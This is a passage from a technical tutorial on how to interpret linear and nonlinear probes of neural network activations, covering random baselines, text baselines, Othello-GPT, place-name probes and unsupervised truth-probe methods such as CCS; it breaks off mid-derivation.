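On the word embeddings, the vectors before any context is added, the probe is more accurate on the random labels than on the real ones, but the code for the random labels is still much longer. When Voita and Titov repeated this comparison with ten different probe settings, accuracy was higher for the random labels in eight of them, while their code was never shorter. Accuracy also ranked the first two contextual layers differently depending on the random seed (97.48 against 97.31 with one seed, 97.38 against 97.48 with another), while the gap between their code lengths stayed large.

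Voita and Titov also tried a second code, in which the message includes the probe's weights and more precise weights take more bits. Training then prunes the parts of the probe that add more bits than they save. Each probe started with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. On the model's first layer, the probe for real tags kept 55 and 35 of these units, while the probe for random labels kept 272 and 260. Both codes showed the same labels and layers to be easier. Voita and Titov take this to mean that needing few examples and needing a small probe both indicate a strong regularity in the data.

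However, a short code does not show which regularity in the activations makes it short. The code for random labels also gets longer from layer to layer, as word identity gets harder to read, so part of the first layer's advantage on real tags may come from word identity. Similarly, if most complaints are angry and anger is easy to read, the labels for complaints will have a short code whether or not the model represents complaints as such.

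### Why untrained networks score well

Random labels are one baseline, and a network with random weights is another. If a probe does well on an untrained network, it is hard to attribute its score on the trained model to training. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained word embeddings and replaced all the weights above them with random matrices.

| Task | Embeddings only | First layer, random | First layer, trained |
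|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, accuracy | 91.3 | 95.7 | 97.8 |
| Parts of speech, code | 462 | 294 | 192 |
| Grammatical relations, accuracy | 80.9 | 90.3 | 94.0 |
| Grammatical relations, code | 175 | 106 | 74 |

A random layer on top of the embeddings raises the accuracy by 4.4 points on parts of speech and by 9.4 on grammatical relations. The random layer hasn't learned any grammar, but it mixes each word's vector with those of its neighbours, and the probe can learn to use the information about context in that mixture. The trained layer's accuracy is only a little higher than the random one's, but the gap in code length is wider. The online code was shorter on the trained layers for all seven tasks. The other code was too, except on the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, where it was slightly shorter on the random second layer than on the trained one.

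Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, give a more general reason, which follows from earlier work on random features. A random feature is a randomly chosen nonlinear function of the input, such as the cosine of a randomly weighted sum. A linear probe fits a weighted sum, and a weighted sum of enough random features can approximate almost any smooth function.

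More precisely, let $z$ be the property, and let $\kappa(x,x')$ be a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. Suppose that $z$ belongs to the space of functions that the kernel generates, and that $f_d$ is a random map to $d$ features for which $f_d(x) \cdot f_d(x')$ approaches $\kappa(x,x')$ as $d$ grows. Then for any $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ above zero there is a width beyond which, with probability at least $1-\delta$, some weights $W$ satisfy

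$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\lVert W f_d(x) - z(x) \rVert^2\big] \le \epsilon.$$

The proposition guarantees that such weights exist, but not that a researcher can find them with a few hundred labels or that the activations of real models are wide enough for the result to matter.

Kutluozen and colleagues tested the second point. They measured a linear probe by $R^2$, the share of the property's variance that it predicts, which is 1 for a perfect probe. In a small simulation with two hidden quantities, an untrained network of about 100 units allowed an almost perfect linear readout. The result was less extreme for DINOv3, a real image model. From 768 components of the trained model, a linear probe recovered the positions of people and animals in drawn scenes with an $R^2$ of 0.88. On the same network with random weights, it reached 0.33, or 0.66 once they tuned the probe's penalty on large weights.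 Training still made a clear difference at that width, but the untrained score is high enough to be a good reason to report that baseline next to the main result.

### Predicting the activations from the property

A linear readout can exist when the property accounts for almost none of what varies in the activations. To tell this apart from a representation that is mainly organised by the property, Kutluozen and colleagues turn the regression round and predict the activations from the property. They call the result reverse predictivity:

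$$R^2_{\text{rev}} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert f(x) - W_{\text{rev}}z(x) - \mu \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert f(x) - \mathbb{E}f \rVert^2}.$$

If an activation has 1,000 unrelated components of equal variance and one of them equals the property, an ordinary probe reads the property perfectly. Predicting the activation from the property recovers only that one component, so $R^2_{\text{rev}}$ is 0.001. No single property could score higher, because no direction has more than a thousandth of the variance. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore divide $R^2_{\text{rev}}$ by a ceiling, the share of variance in the $r$ largest principal directions, where $r$ is the number of independent quantities in $z$.

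In the simulation, with 1,024 units, reverse predictivity was about 0.2 for the untrained network, 0.78 for a trained one, and 0.99 for one trained with a penalty on large weights, although ordinary probes read all three almost perfectly. For DINOv3, reverse predictivity was 0.18 with trained weights and 0.02 with random ones. In one of the two drawing styles, the trained model reached 35% of its ceiling and the random one reached 5%.

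The test gives less clear results on other image sets. On two standard benchmarks, dSprites and MPI3D, probes read the properties better from the trained models than from the random ones, but the trained models had lower reverse predictivity, partly because nearly all the variance of the random networks lay in a few directions. Probes also read the properties better from larger DINOv3 models than from smaller ones, even though the properties accounted for a smaller share of the larger models' variance.

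These experiments all used vision models. Kutluozen and colleagues expect the test to carry over to language models once someone specifies the set of properties. A low score should not be surprising in a language model, since an activation used to predict the next token has to hold much more than whether a message is a complaint. It also does not show that the property is unimportant, because a direction with little variance can still affect the model's behaviour.

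### Too little signal in the test set

Random baselines guard against reading too much into a probe's success, but failures need their own checks. Hai and Li (2026) work out some of these checks for social bias probes in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*. They tested six models, four of them versions of GPT-2, on template sentences about gender, race, religion and age. When every sentence named a group, as in "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor", the probes reached an AUROC of 1.000 for all 24 combinations of model and topic. When only 30% of the sentences named a group and the rest had random labels, the same kind of probe scored between 0.67 and 0.73.

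The models had not changed. Let $m$ be the share of texts that carry any sign of the group, and suppose that a perfect detector places the neutral texts between the two groups. It ranks a pair correctly whenever at least one of the two texts has a sign, and guesses when neither does. The best possible AUROC is then

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\, m(2-m),$$

which is 0.755 at $m = 0.3$. If the neutral texts sit exactly midway, this limit applies to nonlinear probes too, since there is nothing in a neutral text for any probe to find.

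Chance variation then sets how small a signal an experiment can detect. For a fixed probe that has learned nothing, the AUROC on held-out texts averages 0.5 with a variance of exactly

$$\sigma_0^2 = \frac{n_+ + n_- + 1}{12\, n_+ n_-},$$

where $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of positive and negative texts. With 50 of each, $\sigma_0$ is 0.058. A one-sided test at the usual 5% level then needs an AUROC of about 0.595, so a score of 0.55 is no evidence of a signal. It is no evidence against one either. To have an 80% chance of passing the test, the probe's true AUROC must be about 0.644. With 500 of each, the two figures fall to 0.530 and 0.545.

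Hai and Li combine these limits into a detectability threshold. Let $s$ be the distance between the two groups' activations, measured in units of their spread, and $n$ the number of held-out texts. When the signal is weak, the smallest detectable share of informative texts is roughly

$$m^* \approx \frac{2.05\,(z_{1-\delta} + z_{1-\gamma})}{s\sqrt{n}}.$$

The two $z$ values come from the normal distribution and correspond to the accepted rates of false alarms, $\delta$, and misses, $\gamma$. For rates of 5% and 20%, they add up to 2.49. With $s = 1$ and 300 texts, about 29% of the texts must carry a sign of the group, and detecting half that share requires four times as many texts. When the groups are very far apart, $s$ drops out and the threshold for an even chance of detection is about $1.645/\sqrt{3n}$, or 5.5% for 300 texts.

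These thresholds are for an ideal probe. In Hai and Li's synthetic tests, where they knew the right answer, trained probes needed a share 2 to 2.5 times as large. Their formulas also assume a particular arrangement of the activations, which fits the template sentences fairly well but may not fit ordinary text.

The same paper also reports the opposite error. Many studies split one set of texts in several ways and average the scores. These scores depend on one another, so treating five splits as five independent experiments produced false alarms in 22 to 37% of cases instead of the expected 5%.

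### Too few labels to learn from

A large test set doesn't help if the probe had too few examples to learn the property. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes with 32 to a million labels on 20 base models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They built six datasets of matched pairs because single words reveal the label in many publicly available safety datasets, and probes score almost perfectly on some of those with 32 labels. In one pair from the truth dataset, a man served in the United States Army in one statement and in the Marine Corps in the other.

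They measure a probe's error as $E = 1 - \text{AUROC}$, so guessing gives 0.5. On the truth set, with a million labels, the error fell from 0.18 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 0.056 for the largest. For a model with $N$ billion parameters and a probe with $D$ labels, they fit

$$E(N) = 0.15\,N^{-0.22}, \qquad E(N,D) = E(N) + \big(0.5 - E(N)\big)\,\frac{B}{B + D\sqrt{N}},$$

with $B = 3{,}400$. $E(N)$ is the floor that the error approaches as labels accumulate. The fraction at the end is the part of the way from guessing to the floor that the probe still has to cover, and it is one half when $D = B/\sqrt{N}$.

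For a model of 7 billion parameters, the formula predicts an AUROC of about 0.53 with 100 labels, 0.86 with 10,000 and 0.90 with a million. Someone who trained a probe on only 100 labels and tested it on 100 more messages would almost certainly fail to detect the property, even though it is highly decodable.

The formula is only a rough guide. Its typical error on the Qwen2.5 models is 0.03 and its largest is 0.115. It also understates how much the models differ in the number of labels they need. When each model is fitted separately, the smallest needs 8,200 labels to get halfway and the largest needs 240, but the shared formula gives about 4,800 and 400. $B$ also varies by model family, from 400 for Qwen3.5 to 3,400 for Qwen2.5, and by task. The formula therefore can't be used to predict how many labels a new property will need, though a few smaller models from the same family can help.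 Laws fitted to those smaller models predicted the next model's error to within 0.02 in 72% of cases. All 20 models were finished base models, so the fit doesn't cover checkpoints from partway through pretraining.

None of this contradicts Tyagi and Heimersheim's claim that a handful of positive examples can be enough. The number a probe needs depends on how clearly the property shows in the activations, and Wu and Wei chose pairs that differ in little else.

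Wu and Wei's comparison of two probes also bears on the dispute over size. On a model with 7 billion parameters, one probe reads the last token at a single layer and has 3,584 weights, while the other reads every token at every layer and has 100,352. On the truth set with Qwen2.5-32B, the smaller probe had the lower error up to about 9,100 labels, and the larger one had the lower error beyond that. Wu and Wei predicted this crossover at 9,300 labels using only results from smaller models. So even a researcher who accepts Pimentel and colleagues' argument and wants the most accurate probe should often choose the simpler one. However, the two probes also differ in what they read, so size alone does not explain the crossover.

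### When does a failed probe count as evidence of absence?

Suppose the shop's probe for complaints has an AUROC of 0.505 on held-out messages. If there are 100 messages, half of them complaints, the probe's true AUROC could easily be 0.60. If there are 5,000, its true AUROC is unlikely to be above about 0.52. The result on 5,000 messages is evidence that this fitted probe does not detect complaints, but a better-trained probe still might.

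To rule that out, the researcher should train on increasing numbers of labels and see whether the score moves. A flat curve is not enough by itself, since Wu and Wei's curves also stay near 0.5 at first. It helps to run the same procedure, with the same number of labels, on a similarly subtle property that the model is known to represent. If the procedure finds that property but misses complaints, lack of data becomes a less likely explanation. The researcher must also try several layers and token positions, and check that the messages contain enough evidence for a person to label them.

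A null result that passes these checks supports only the claim that probes of this kind, trained on about this many labels, cannot read the property from these activations. That may be enough for the shop to give up on the probe as a filter, but it is much weaker evidence that the information is missing from the model. If a person can tell from the text which messages are complaints, and the activations preserve the text, then the activations contain that information in some form. As with the four messages about parcels and zips, a linear probe can miss it completely even though the model's next layer can use it.

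## Did the model compute the property, or was it plain in the text?

A text baseline shows how much of a probe's score the words alone could account for, but there is more than one way to compare the two scores. Suppose the shop has 1,000 messages, half of them complaints, and 400 of the 500 complaints contain the word "refund", which no other message does. A program that labels a message a complaint only if it contains "refund" gets 900 messages right, so the text baseline is 90%.

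### Giving the probe the baseline's input

Subtracting the baseline's accuracy from the probe's can hide information that the layer adds, as *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) points out. Suppose a layer has lost the word "refund" but marks the 100 complaints that don't contain it, which only the context reveals. A probe on that layer correctly labels those 100 complaints and the 500 messages that aren't complaints, or 600 of the 1,000 messages. Subtraction gives 60% − 90% = −30 points, even though the layer holds exactly the information that the word search lacks.

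Their remedy is to give the baseline's input to the probe as well. If $B$ is that input and $h$ is the activation, the conditional gain is

$$\mathrm{Perf}([B; h]) - \mathrm{Perf}([B; 0]),$$

where Perf is a probe's performance, the square brackets join two vectors into one, and the zeros take the place of the missing activation. In the shop, the first probe labels all 1,000 messages correctly and the second 900, so the gain is 10 points.

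Hewitt and colleagues used this method to settle whether ELMo's first layer holds more information about parts of speech than its second or only makes words easier to identify, a question Hewitt and Liang had reopened. Their baseline was the model's own word embeddings. Subtracting the baseline's usable information from each layer's gives a gain of 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second. The conditional gains are 0.22 and 0.20, so the first layer is still ahead, but by half as much. In RoBERTa, subtraction made information about parts of speech seem to fade in the later layers, but the conditional gains show that only the information already available in the embeddings fades.

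### A scale from the baseline to the ceiling

A gain of 10 points is impressive if only 10 were available and modest if 50 were. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, therefore adds an upper reference point. Let $T$ be the property, $O$ a restricted description of the input, such as word counts, and $I$ the full input. The highest $R^2$ that any predictor can reach from each is

$$\rho_O^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(T\mid O)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}, \qquad \rho_I^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(T\mid I)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}.$$

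The first value is the baseline, which Garg calls the floor, and the second is the ceiling. The distance between them is the headroom. A probe with a score of $R_H^2$ recovers the share

$$U = \frac{R_H^2 - \rho_O^2}{\rho_I^2 - \rho_O^2}$$

of it. For properties that are categories, Garg puts accuracy in place of $R^2$. If the shop's probe reaches 95%, with a baseline of 90% and a ceiling of 100%, then $U$ is 0.5.

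Outside simulations, nobody can calculate the baseline exactly. Garg estimates it by training linear and nonlinear predictors on $O$, choosing the best on one set of examples and scoring it on another. This doesn't require access to the language model, so anyone can do it for a probe whose texts, labels and splits are public.

An estimated text baseline measures only how well a simple predictor can do from the wording after training on the probe's own labels. A probe can therefore beat the baseline without contradicting Pimentel and colleagues' argument that activations cannot hold more information than the text. The language model has also been through pretraining, and knowledge from pretraining, or computation on the text, can raise the probe's score above the baseline.

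### Othello-GPT

A board game is the clearest test case, because a short program can work out the right answer from the text. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move flips the opponent's discs that lie in a line between the new disc and another of the player's discs.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as A4 or H6, and the model had to predict the next one. It never received the rules or a picture of the board. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. Memorised games cannot explain this, because a version trained without any game that opens at C5, one of the four possible first moves, still had an error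 rate of 0.02%.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. Their best linear probe was wrong on 20.4% of squares, not much better than the 26.7% for an untrained network. A probe with a hidden layer was wrong on only 1.7%. The same kind of probe was wrong on at least 25.4% when applied to the untrained network, so it could not compute the board on its own. They concluded that the model represents the board nonlinearly.

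Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a linear probe was much more accurate when they labeled each disc "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player whose turn it was, instead of black or white. With these labels the probe reached 99.6% accuracy at its best layer, against 75.0% with the black and white labels.

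A disc is black if it is "mine" and black is playing, or "yours" and white is playing. A probe for colour therefore has to combine two features, as with the four messages about parcels and zips, so it needs a hidden layer. The rules of Othello treat both players alike, so the model doesn't have to represent absolute colours. The representation looked nonlinear because the researchers labelled discs as black or white instead of "mine" or "yours".

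Both groups also changed the model's activations to see whether its predicted moves would change to match. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations step by step until the probe classified one disc as flipped. They repeated this at every later layer, because later layers otherwise bring back information about the original board. They compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each wrong or missing move as an error. On 1,000 positions that can occur in a game, the average fell from 2.68 errors without the change to 0.12 with it. On 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

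Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by adding the linear probe's direction to the activations. Errors averaged 0.10 after flipping a disc and 0.02 after erasing one, compared with about 2.7 without the change. So the model's moves depend on what these probes read, but they may not depend on the board alone. From about the middle of a game, the model's predicted moves are often correct at an earlier layer than its board is. As the board fills up, a larger share of the empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough to predict them. Changing the board in the activations still worked in this phase, with 0.112 errors compared with 1.988, so the model seems to use both the board and a simpler rule.

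Othello-GPT is tiny, and these experiments are several years old. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on the game. They report that they recovered the board without supervision with up to 99% accuracy, and that the models learned highly similar board features.

### What the list of moves gives away

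Part of the board is plain in the text, because a square outside the middle four is empty exactly when its name does not appear in the list of moves. Telling empty squares from occupied ones therefore takes little computation, and Nanda and colleagues could already do it with 98.9% accuracy after the first layer's attention in Othello-GPT. In Garg's tests, where about 46% of squares are empty, the linear probe for black, white and empty scores 0.74. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest at random would score almost the same, 0.46 + 0.54/2 = 0.73.

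Garg compares the probes with three baselines. Each receives more information than the last, but none simulates a flip. The richest baseline records which player placed each disc, so it describes the board as it would look if no disc ever changed colour. The ceiling is exactly 1 because the moves determine the board. The last three columns give $U$, the share of the gap between baseline and ceiling that each probe closes.

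| What the baseline receives | Baseline accuracy | Linear probe, black/white (0.74) | Nonlinear probe, black/white (0.89) | Linear probe, mine/yours (0.99) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The square and the move number | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Also which of the last four moves, if any, was there | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Also who placed each disc, and when | 0.80 | −0.30 | 0.45 | 0.92 |

The baseline accuracies are for black and white; with the other labels, they are at most 0.01 higher. For the linear black/white probe, the last row works out as

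$$U = \frac{0.74 - 0.80}{1 - 0.80} = -0.30.$$

The probe could get its score even if Othello-GPT had not followed the disc flips. But with the labels "mine" and "yours", a linear probe recovers 92% of what the flips add, which is strong evidence that the model's activations reflect them.

The −0.30 overstates how far the probe falls short of the baseline, because the baseline could use nonlinear predictors while the probe was limited to linear ones. When Garg made both linear, the baseline fell to 0.76 and the score rose to −0.07. The linear black/white probe is therefore not much worse than the baseline, but its conditional gain was −0.001, so it adds nothing to the record of who placed each disc.

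The 0.45 for the nonlinear probe is too low for a different reason. Garg trained it on only about 4,700 positions per square. Nanda and colleagues report 98.7% for a probe of this kind. If their test games are comparable, that would put $U$ at about 0.93.

Comparing the probe only with an untrained network would have been too easy a test. Li and colleagues' best linear probe scores 79.6%, which beats the 73.3% from their untrained network but not the 80% from a baseline that uses no network.

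### Place names

Text baselines matter just as much for language models. Gurnee and Tegmark reported in 2024 that linear probes can predict the coordinates of a place from Llama-2's activations at the last token of its name. The names contain clues to location because spelling often reveals the language, and some of the texts give more of the location, as in "Iowa's Dallas County". Garg built a baseline from counts of two- to four-character sequences in each name and set the ceiling to 1.

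| Places | Baseline $R^2$ | Probe, 7B model | Probe, 70B model | $U$, 7B | $U$, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| United States | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 | −0.17 | 0.04 |

The spelling of place names alone accounts for a large part of the raw scores for the world and the United States, but the probes recover most of what remains. Llama-2's activations therefore contain information about where places are that the baseline cannot learn from the names.

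The results for New York City don't support the same conclusion. The baseline's 95% interval runs from 0.29 to 0.37, and the larger model's probe is within it while the smaller model's is below it. Gurnee and Tegmark suggested that larger models might form a spatial model of the city, but a larger model could also just be better at using the borough names and numbers in the text. When Gurnee and Tegmark tested the probes on boroughs left out of the probes' training data, the probes did only slightly better than chance.

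The baseline also depends on how researchers split the data. It reaches only 0.16 for the release dates of songs, films and books, compared with 0.60 for the dates of historical figures. Garg suggests this is because the split keeps all of a creator's works on the same side, so clues learned from one creator's titles don't help with another's.

### When the headroom shrinks

There is no headroom if every complaint contains "refund" and no other message does, because the baseline then reaches the ceiling. There is none either if the shop's system cuts every message off after the greeting. In that case the ceiling drops to the baseline, since even a perfect reader could not pick out the complaints. Garg proves a bound for each case. Suppose the property $T$ depends on the restricted input $O$ and on something hidden, $Z$, about which the rest of the input, $X$, gives evidence. The headroom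 $\Delta$ then satisfies both

$$\Delta \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[L(O)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(Z\mid O)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Delta \le \frac{M^2\,\mathrm{MI}(X;Z\mid O)}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(T)}.$$

$L(O)$ limits how fast $T$ can change with $Z$, and $M$ limits how much $T$ can change in total. MI is the mutual information between $X$ and $Z$ given $O$. The first bound is small when the property hardly depends on $Z$, and the second is small when the evidence contains little information about $Z$.

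A raw score can therefore fall on new data even if the model represents the property as well as the data allow. Garg shows this with small transformers trained on simulated meta-analyses, which combine several studies of one effect. Each study $i$ reports an estimate and its sampling variance $\sigma_i^2$. The true effects also differ between studies, with a variance $\tau^2$ that the model is not given. A study's proper weight is $1/(\sigma_i^2+\tau^2)$, so the model has to infer $\tau^2$ from how widely the estimates scatter. The probe predicts the logarithm of the total weight, and the baseline uses only the sampling variances.

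Garg then changed the simulation so that most of the variance came from sampling. Because the data are simulated, the baseline and ceiling are exact.

| | Original data | Changed data |
|---|---|---|
| Probe $R^2$ | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Baseline | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Headroom | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| Share recovered, $U$ | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The headroom shrank mostly because the ceiling fell, since noisier estimates contain less information about $\tau^2$. The probe recovers about the same share of the remaining headroom. With linear probes throughout, the gain over the baseline fell from 0.58 to 0.31, while the headroom fell from 0.62 to 0.33. Conditional probing alone would have suggested that the representation had become worse, because it measures only the gain.

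Prediction error nonetheless rose 12- to 15-fold on the new data for all but the smallest model. On the original data, the error had been within 3% of that of an ideal method that is given $\tau^2$. On the new data, it was 2.1 to 2.6 times that method's error. Some of this gap is unavoidable, since the model has to infer $\tau^2$ from poorer evidence. Garg did not calculate the lowest error possible without knowing $\tau^2$, so it is unclear how much of the gap a better model could close.

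### When the two sets of texts already differ

The baseline is hardest to get right when the property is which of two sets a text belongs to. Braun's study of contamination, where a model has seen a benchmark's questions during training, is an example. The probe is meant to separate the suspect questions from a reference set that the model has not seen, and it has to do this better than the strongest text baseline available.

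Braun also requires a reference set chosen so that, without contamination, someone who sees only the text of a question could not guess better than chance which set it comes from. A random split made before training meets this condition exactly. A specially written set can come close, but most benchmarks don't have one. GSM1k is an example, written to match the maths benchmark GSM8K on difficulty, number of steps and size of answer.

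An earlier probe by Liu and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.698 on texts split by date. The AUROC was only 0.540 and 0.519 on models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated, where both sets of questions came from the same dataset. This suggests that matching the texts matters, but the models also differed, which may explain part of the drop.

The probe in Braun's study uses activations only from the question, before any answer. Contamination makes a model better at answering, so a probe that also used activations from the correct answer might detect only that the model assigns that answer a high probability. The probe would then measure the inflated benchmark score a second time without explaining it.

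Even a good text baseline can mislead if it is a single number for all layers. In six tests on Pythia models, Braun found that surface differences are easier to read at some layers than at others, by up to 29.1 points of accuracy for texts split by date. The study corrects for this, but the correction is an estimate, and in repeated runs it varied 1.30 to 1.56 times as much as the results expected by chance. When Braun accounted for that variation, the p-value of the only significant result rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745, which is no longer significant.

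The method found no contamination in four well-matched comparisons. It also found none in models that were known to be contaminated, so a negative result doesn't show that a model is uncontaminated.

### Where should the baseline stop?

A program that simulates the flips gets every square of an Othello board right from the list of moves. If that program counted as a text baseline, no probe could score higher, so no probe could show anything about Othello-GPT. Garg excludes flips from the baseline because the question is whether the model follows them. Deciding what to exclude is harder for ordinary language, where a baseline could use word counts, sentence structure or even another language model. Garg recommends choosing the baseline before looking at the probe's scores, and reporting several baselines of increasing strength when no single choice is obvious.

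The ceiling is also uncertain for most language-model probes. Garg sets it to 1 because there is no good way to estimate how well anyone could locate a place from its name. If the true ceiling for world places were 0.95, the smaller Llama-2's score would rise from 0.70 to 0.79. With the ceiling still at 1, a better text baseline that reached 0.70 instead of 0.61 would lower the score to 0.60. These scores are only approximate because the two errors have opposite effects and their sizes are unknown.

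$U$ is unstable when the baseline is close to the ceiling. With a baseline of 0.97 and a ceiling of 1, a change of one percentage point in accuracy changes $U$ by a third. Garg's text baselines are that close to the ceiling for user attributes such as age and education, and for two sets of true and false statements about numbers, so the raw scores are more informative than $U$ in those cases.

Even if a probe only matches its baseline, the model may still compute the property, because it may do so from the same words the baseline uses. To find out, researchers need texts in which those words don't reveal the property. The shop could test its probe on the 100 complaints that never mention a refund, mixed with the 500 other messages. The word search cannot find any of those complaints, so a probe that ranks them above the other messages must be using other information.

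## Does the probe read the intended concept or something that goes with it?

A probe fitted on messages to the shop's chatbot may detect complaints, the anger that often comes with them, or a mixture of the two. The main way to find out is a transfer test, which applies the fitted probe, unchanged, to messages where anger and complaints no longer go together. As before, $T$ is 1 for a complaint and $N$ is 1 for an angry message. The table gives the AUROC of four possible probe scores, with the original messages in the first row.

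| Complaints that are angry | Other messages that are angry | $T$ | $T+0.5N$ | $T+1.5N$ | $N$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 90% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.10 |

On the original messages, $T+1.5N$ performs almost perfectly. Its performance drops to 0.75 when anger is equally common in both groups, and when the correlation reverses, it ranks most pairs in the wrong order. Klein's score, $T+0.5N$, still passes every time. A transfer test therefore detects a probe that relies heavily on anger but misses one that relies on it a little.

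### Looking for truth without labels

True statements tend to be likelier text than false ones, and more people believe them, so a probe for truth could be reading either property. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on labeled true and false statements in 2023, in a paper whose title claimed that a model's internal state "knows when it's lying". Labels of this kind record what people take to be true, including their mistakes. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had already proposed a method that needs none. They reasoned that truth obeys logic, since a statement and its negation can't both be true, and that few other features in a model would do the same. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), has four steps:

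1. Turn each question, such as "Are cats mammals?", into one text that answers "Yes" ($x^+$) and one that answers "No" ($x^-$), and record the model's activation for each.
2. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". Otherwise the last word would be the easiest difference to find.
3. Fit a linear probe that gives each text a probability $p$ of being true, by minimising the average over all questions of
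$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2.$$
4. Answer "Yes" if the average of $p(x^+)$ and $1-p(x^-)$ is above 0.5.

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is small when one of them is close to 0, which stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05. The probe's answer is the average of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.85, a fairly confident "Yes". The loss does not determine which side of the probe means "true", so Burns and colleagues scored both assignments and kept the better one.

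CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across ten datasets and five models, all now old, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a logistic probe trained with labels. To break the correlation between what is true and what the model is about to write, Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions before each new one. This had little effect on most models, but it lowered the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%, so it was probably not just reading the answer the model was about to give.

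Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested CCS and the probes of Azaria and Mitchell and found that both fail to generalise "in very basic ways". Their blog post, *still no lie detector for llms*, gives the model as LLaMA 30b. The best-known failure is on statements containing "not". Marks and Tegmark report that Azaria and Mitchell's probes did not generalise to these statements and that CCS had similar trouble.

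CCS also has a more basic flaw. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that a probe for any yes-or-no property $h$ of the questions, such as whether a question mentions a cat, can reach as low a CCS loss as a probe for truth can. If $p(x^+) = h$ and $p(x^-) = 1-h$, the first term of the loss is $(h-h)^2 = 0$, and the second is 0 because either $h$ or $1-h$ is 0.

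The proof shows only that such functions exist. A linear probe may be unable to express them, or training may never find them, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They had Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, process film reviews followed by the label "positive" or "negative", and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. CCS identified the sentiment of these reviews no better than chance. Many of its 50 runs, which differed only in their random starting point, separated "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy. Principal component analysis and clustering, two standard methods that do not use the logic of truth, also picked out the added words.

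More realistic distractions had similar effects. When each prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, CCS predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In another test, a few examples showed that Alice always gives wrong answers about companies, and nearly half the CCS probes then gave her wrong answer for new companies. Farquhar and colleagues add that the probes in the first test may have detected only whether Alice's "positive" or "negative" matched the label at the end, rather than her opinion itself.

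Logistic probes trained with labels worked well in all these experiments, so sentiment was still decodable. Nothing in the CCS objective favors it over a more prominent feature. Farquhar and colleagues expect the problem to persist in methods after CCS, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what various people and groups believe, and those beliefs are also logically consistent.

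### Statements that break the correlation

Marks and Tegmark used labelled statements to test whether a probe trained on one set also works on another. They wrote simple statements from fixed templates, so that each set had one topic and one form. One set had statements like "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", and another had statements like "The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'".

Negation is a good test because it separates truth from likelihood. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B assigns "France" the highest probability of any country, which makes the statement false. The correlation between a statement's truth and the log probability the model assigns to it was 0.85 for cities and 0.95 for Spanish translations, but −0.63 and −0.89 for the negated versions. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on text that makes no factual claim and ends in either the most likely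 token or the hundredth most likely. These probes did well on the translations without negation and worse than chance on datasets where the true statements are the unlikely ones. Likelihood alone therefore can't explain a truth probe that works on both kinds of dataset.

Training on statements together with their opposites improved transfer. A simple model with two directions shows why. Let $\tau$ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $\pi$ be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Suppose that, apart from noise and a constant, the activation is

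$$h = \tau\, g + \tau\pi\, q.$$

The direction $g$ represents truth in both affirmative and negated statements, while $q$ represents something that goes with truth in affirmative statements and with falsehood in negated ones. Marks and Tegmark give the example of close association: "Paris" and "France" go together in both the true "Paris is in France" and the false "Paris is not in France". Bürger and colleagues gave a two-dimensional account of this kind in 2024.

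A difference-of-means probe fitted only on affirmative statements finds the direction $2(g+q)$. For a negated statement, where $h = \tau(g-q)$, its score is

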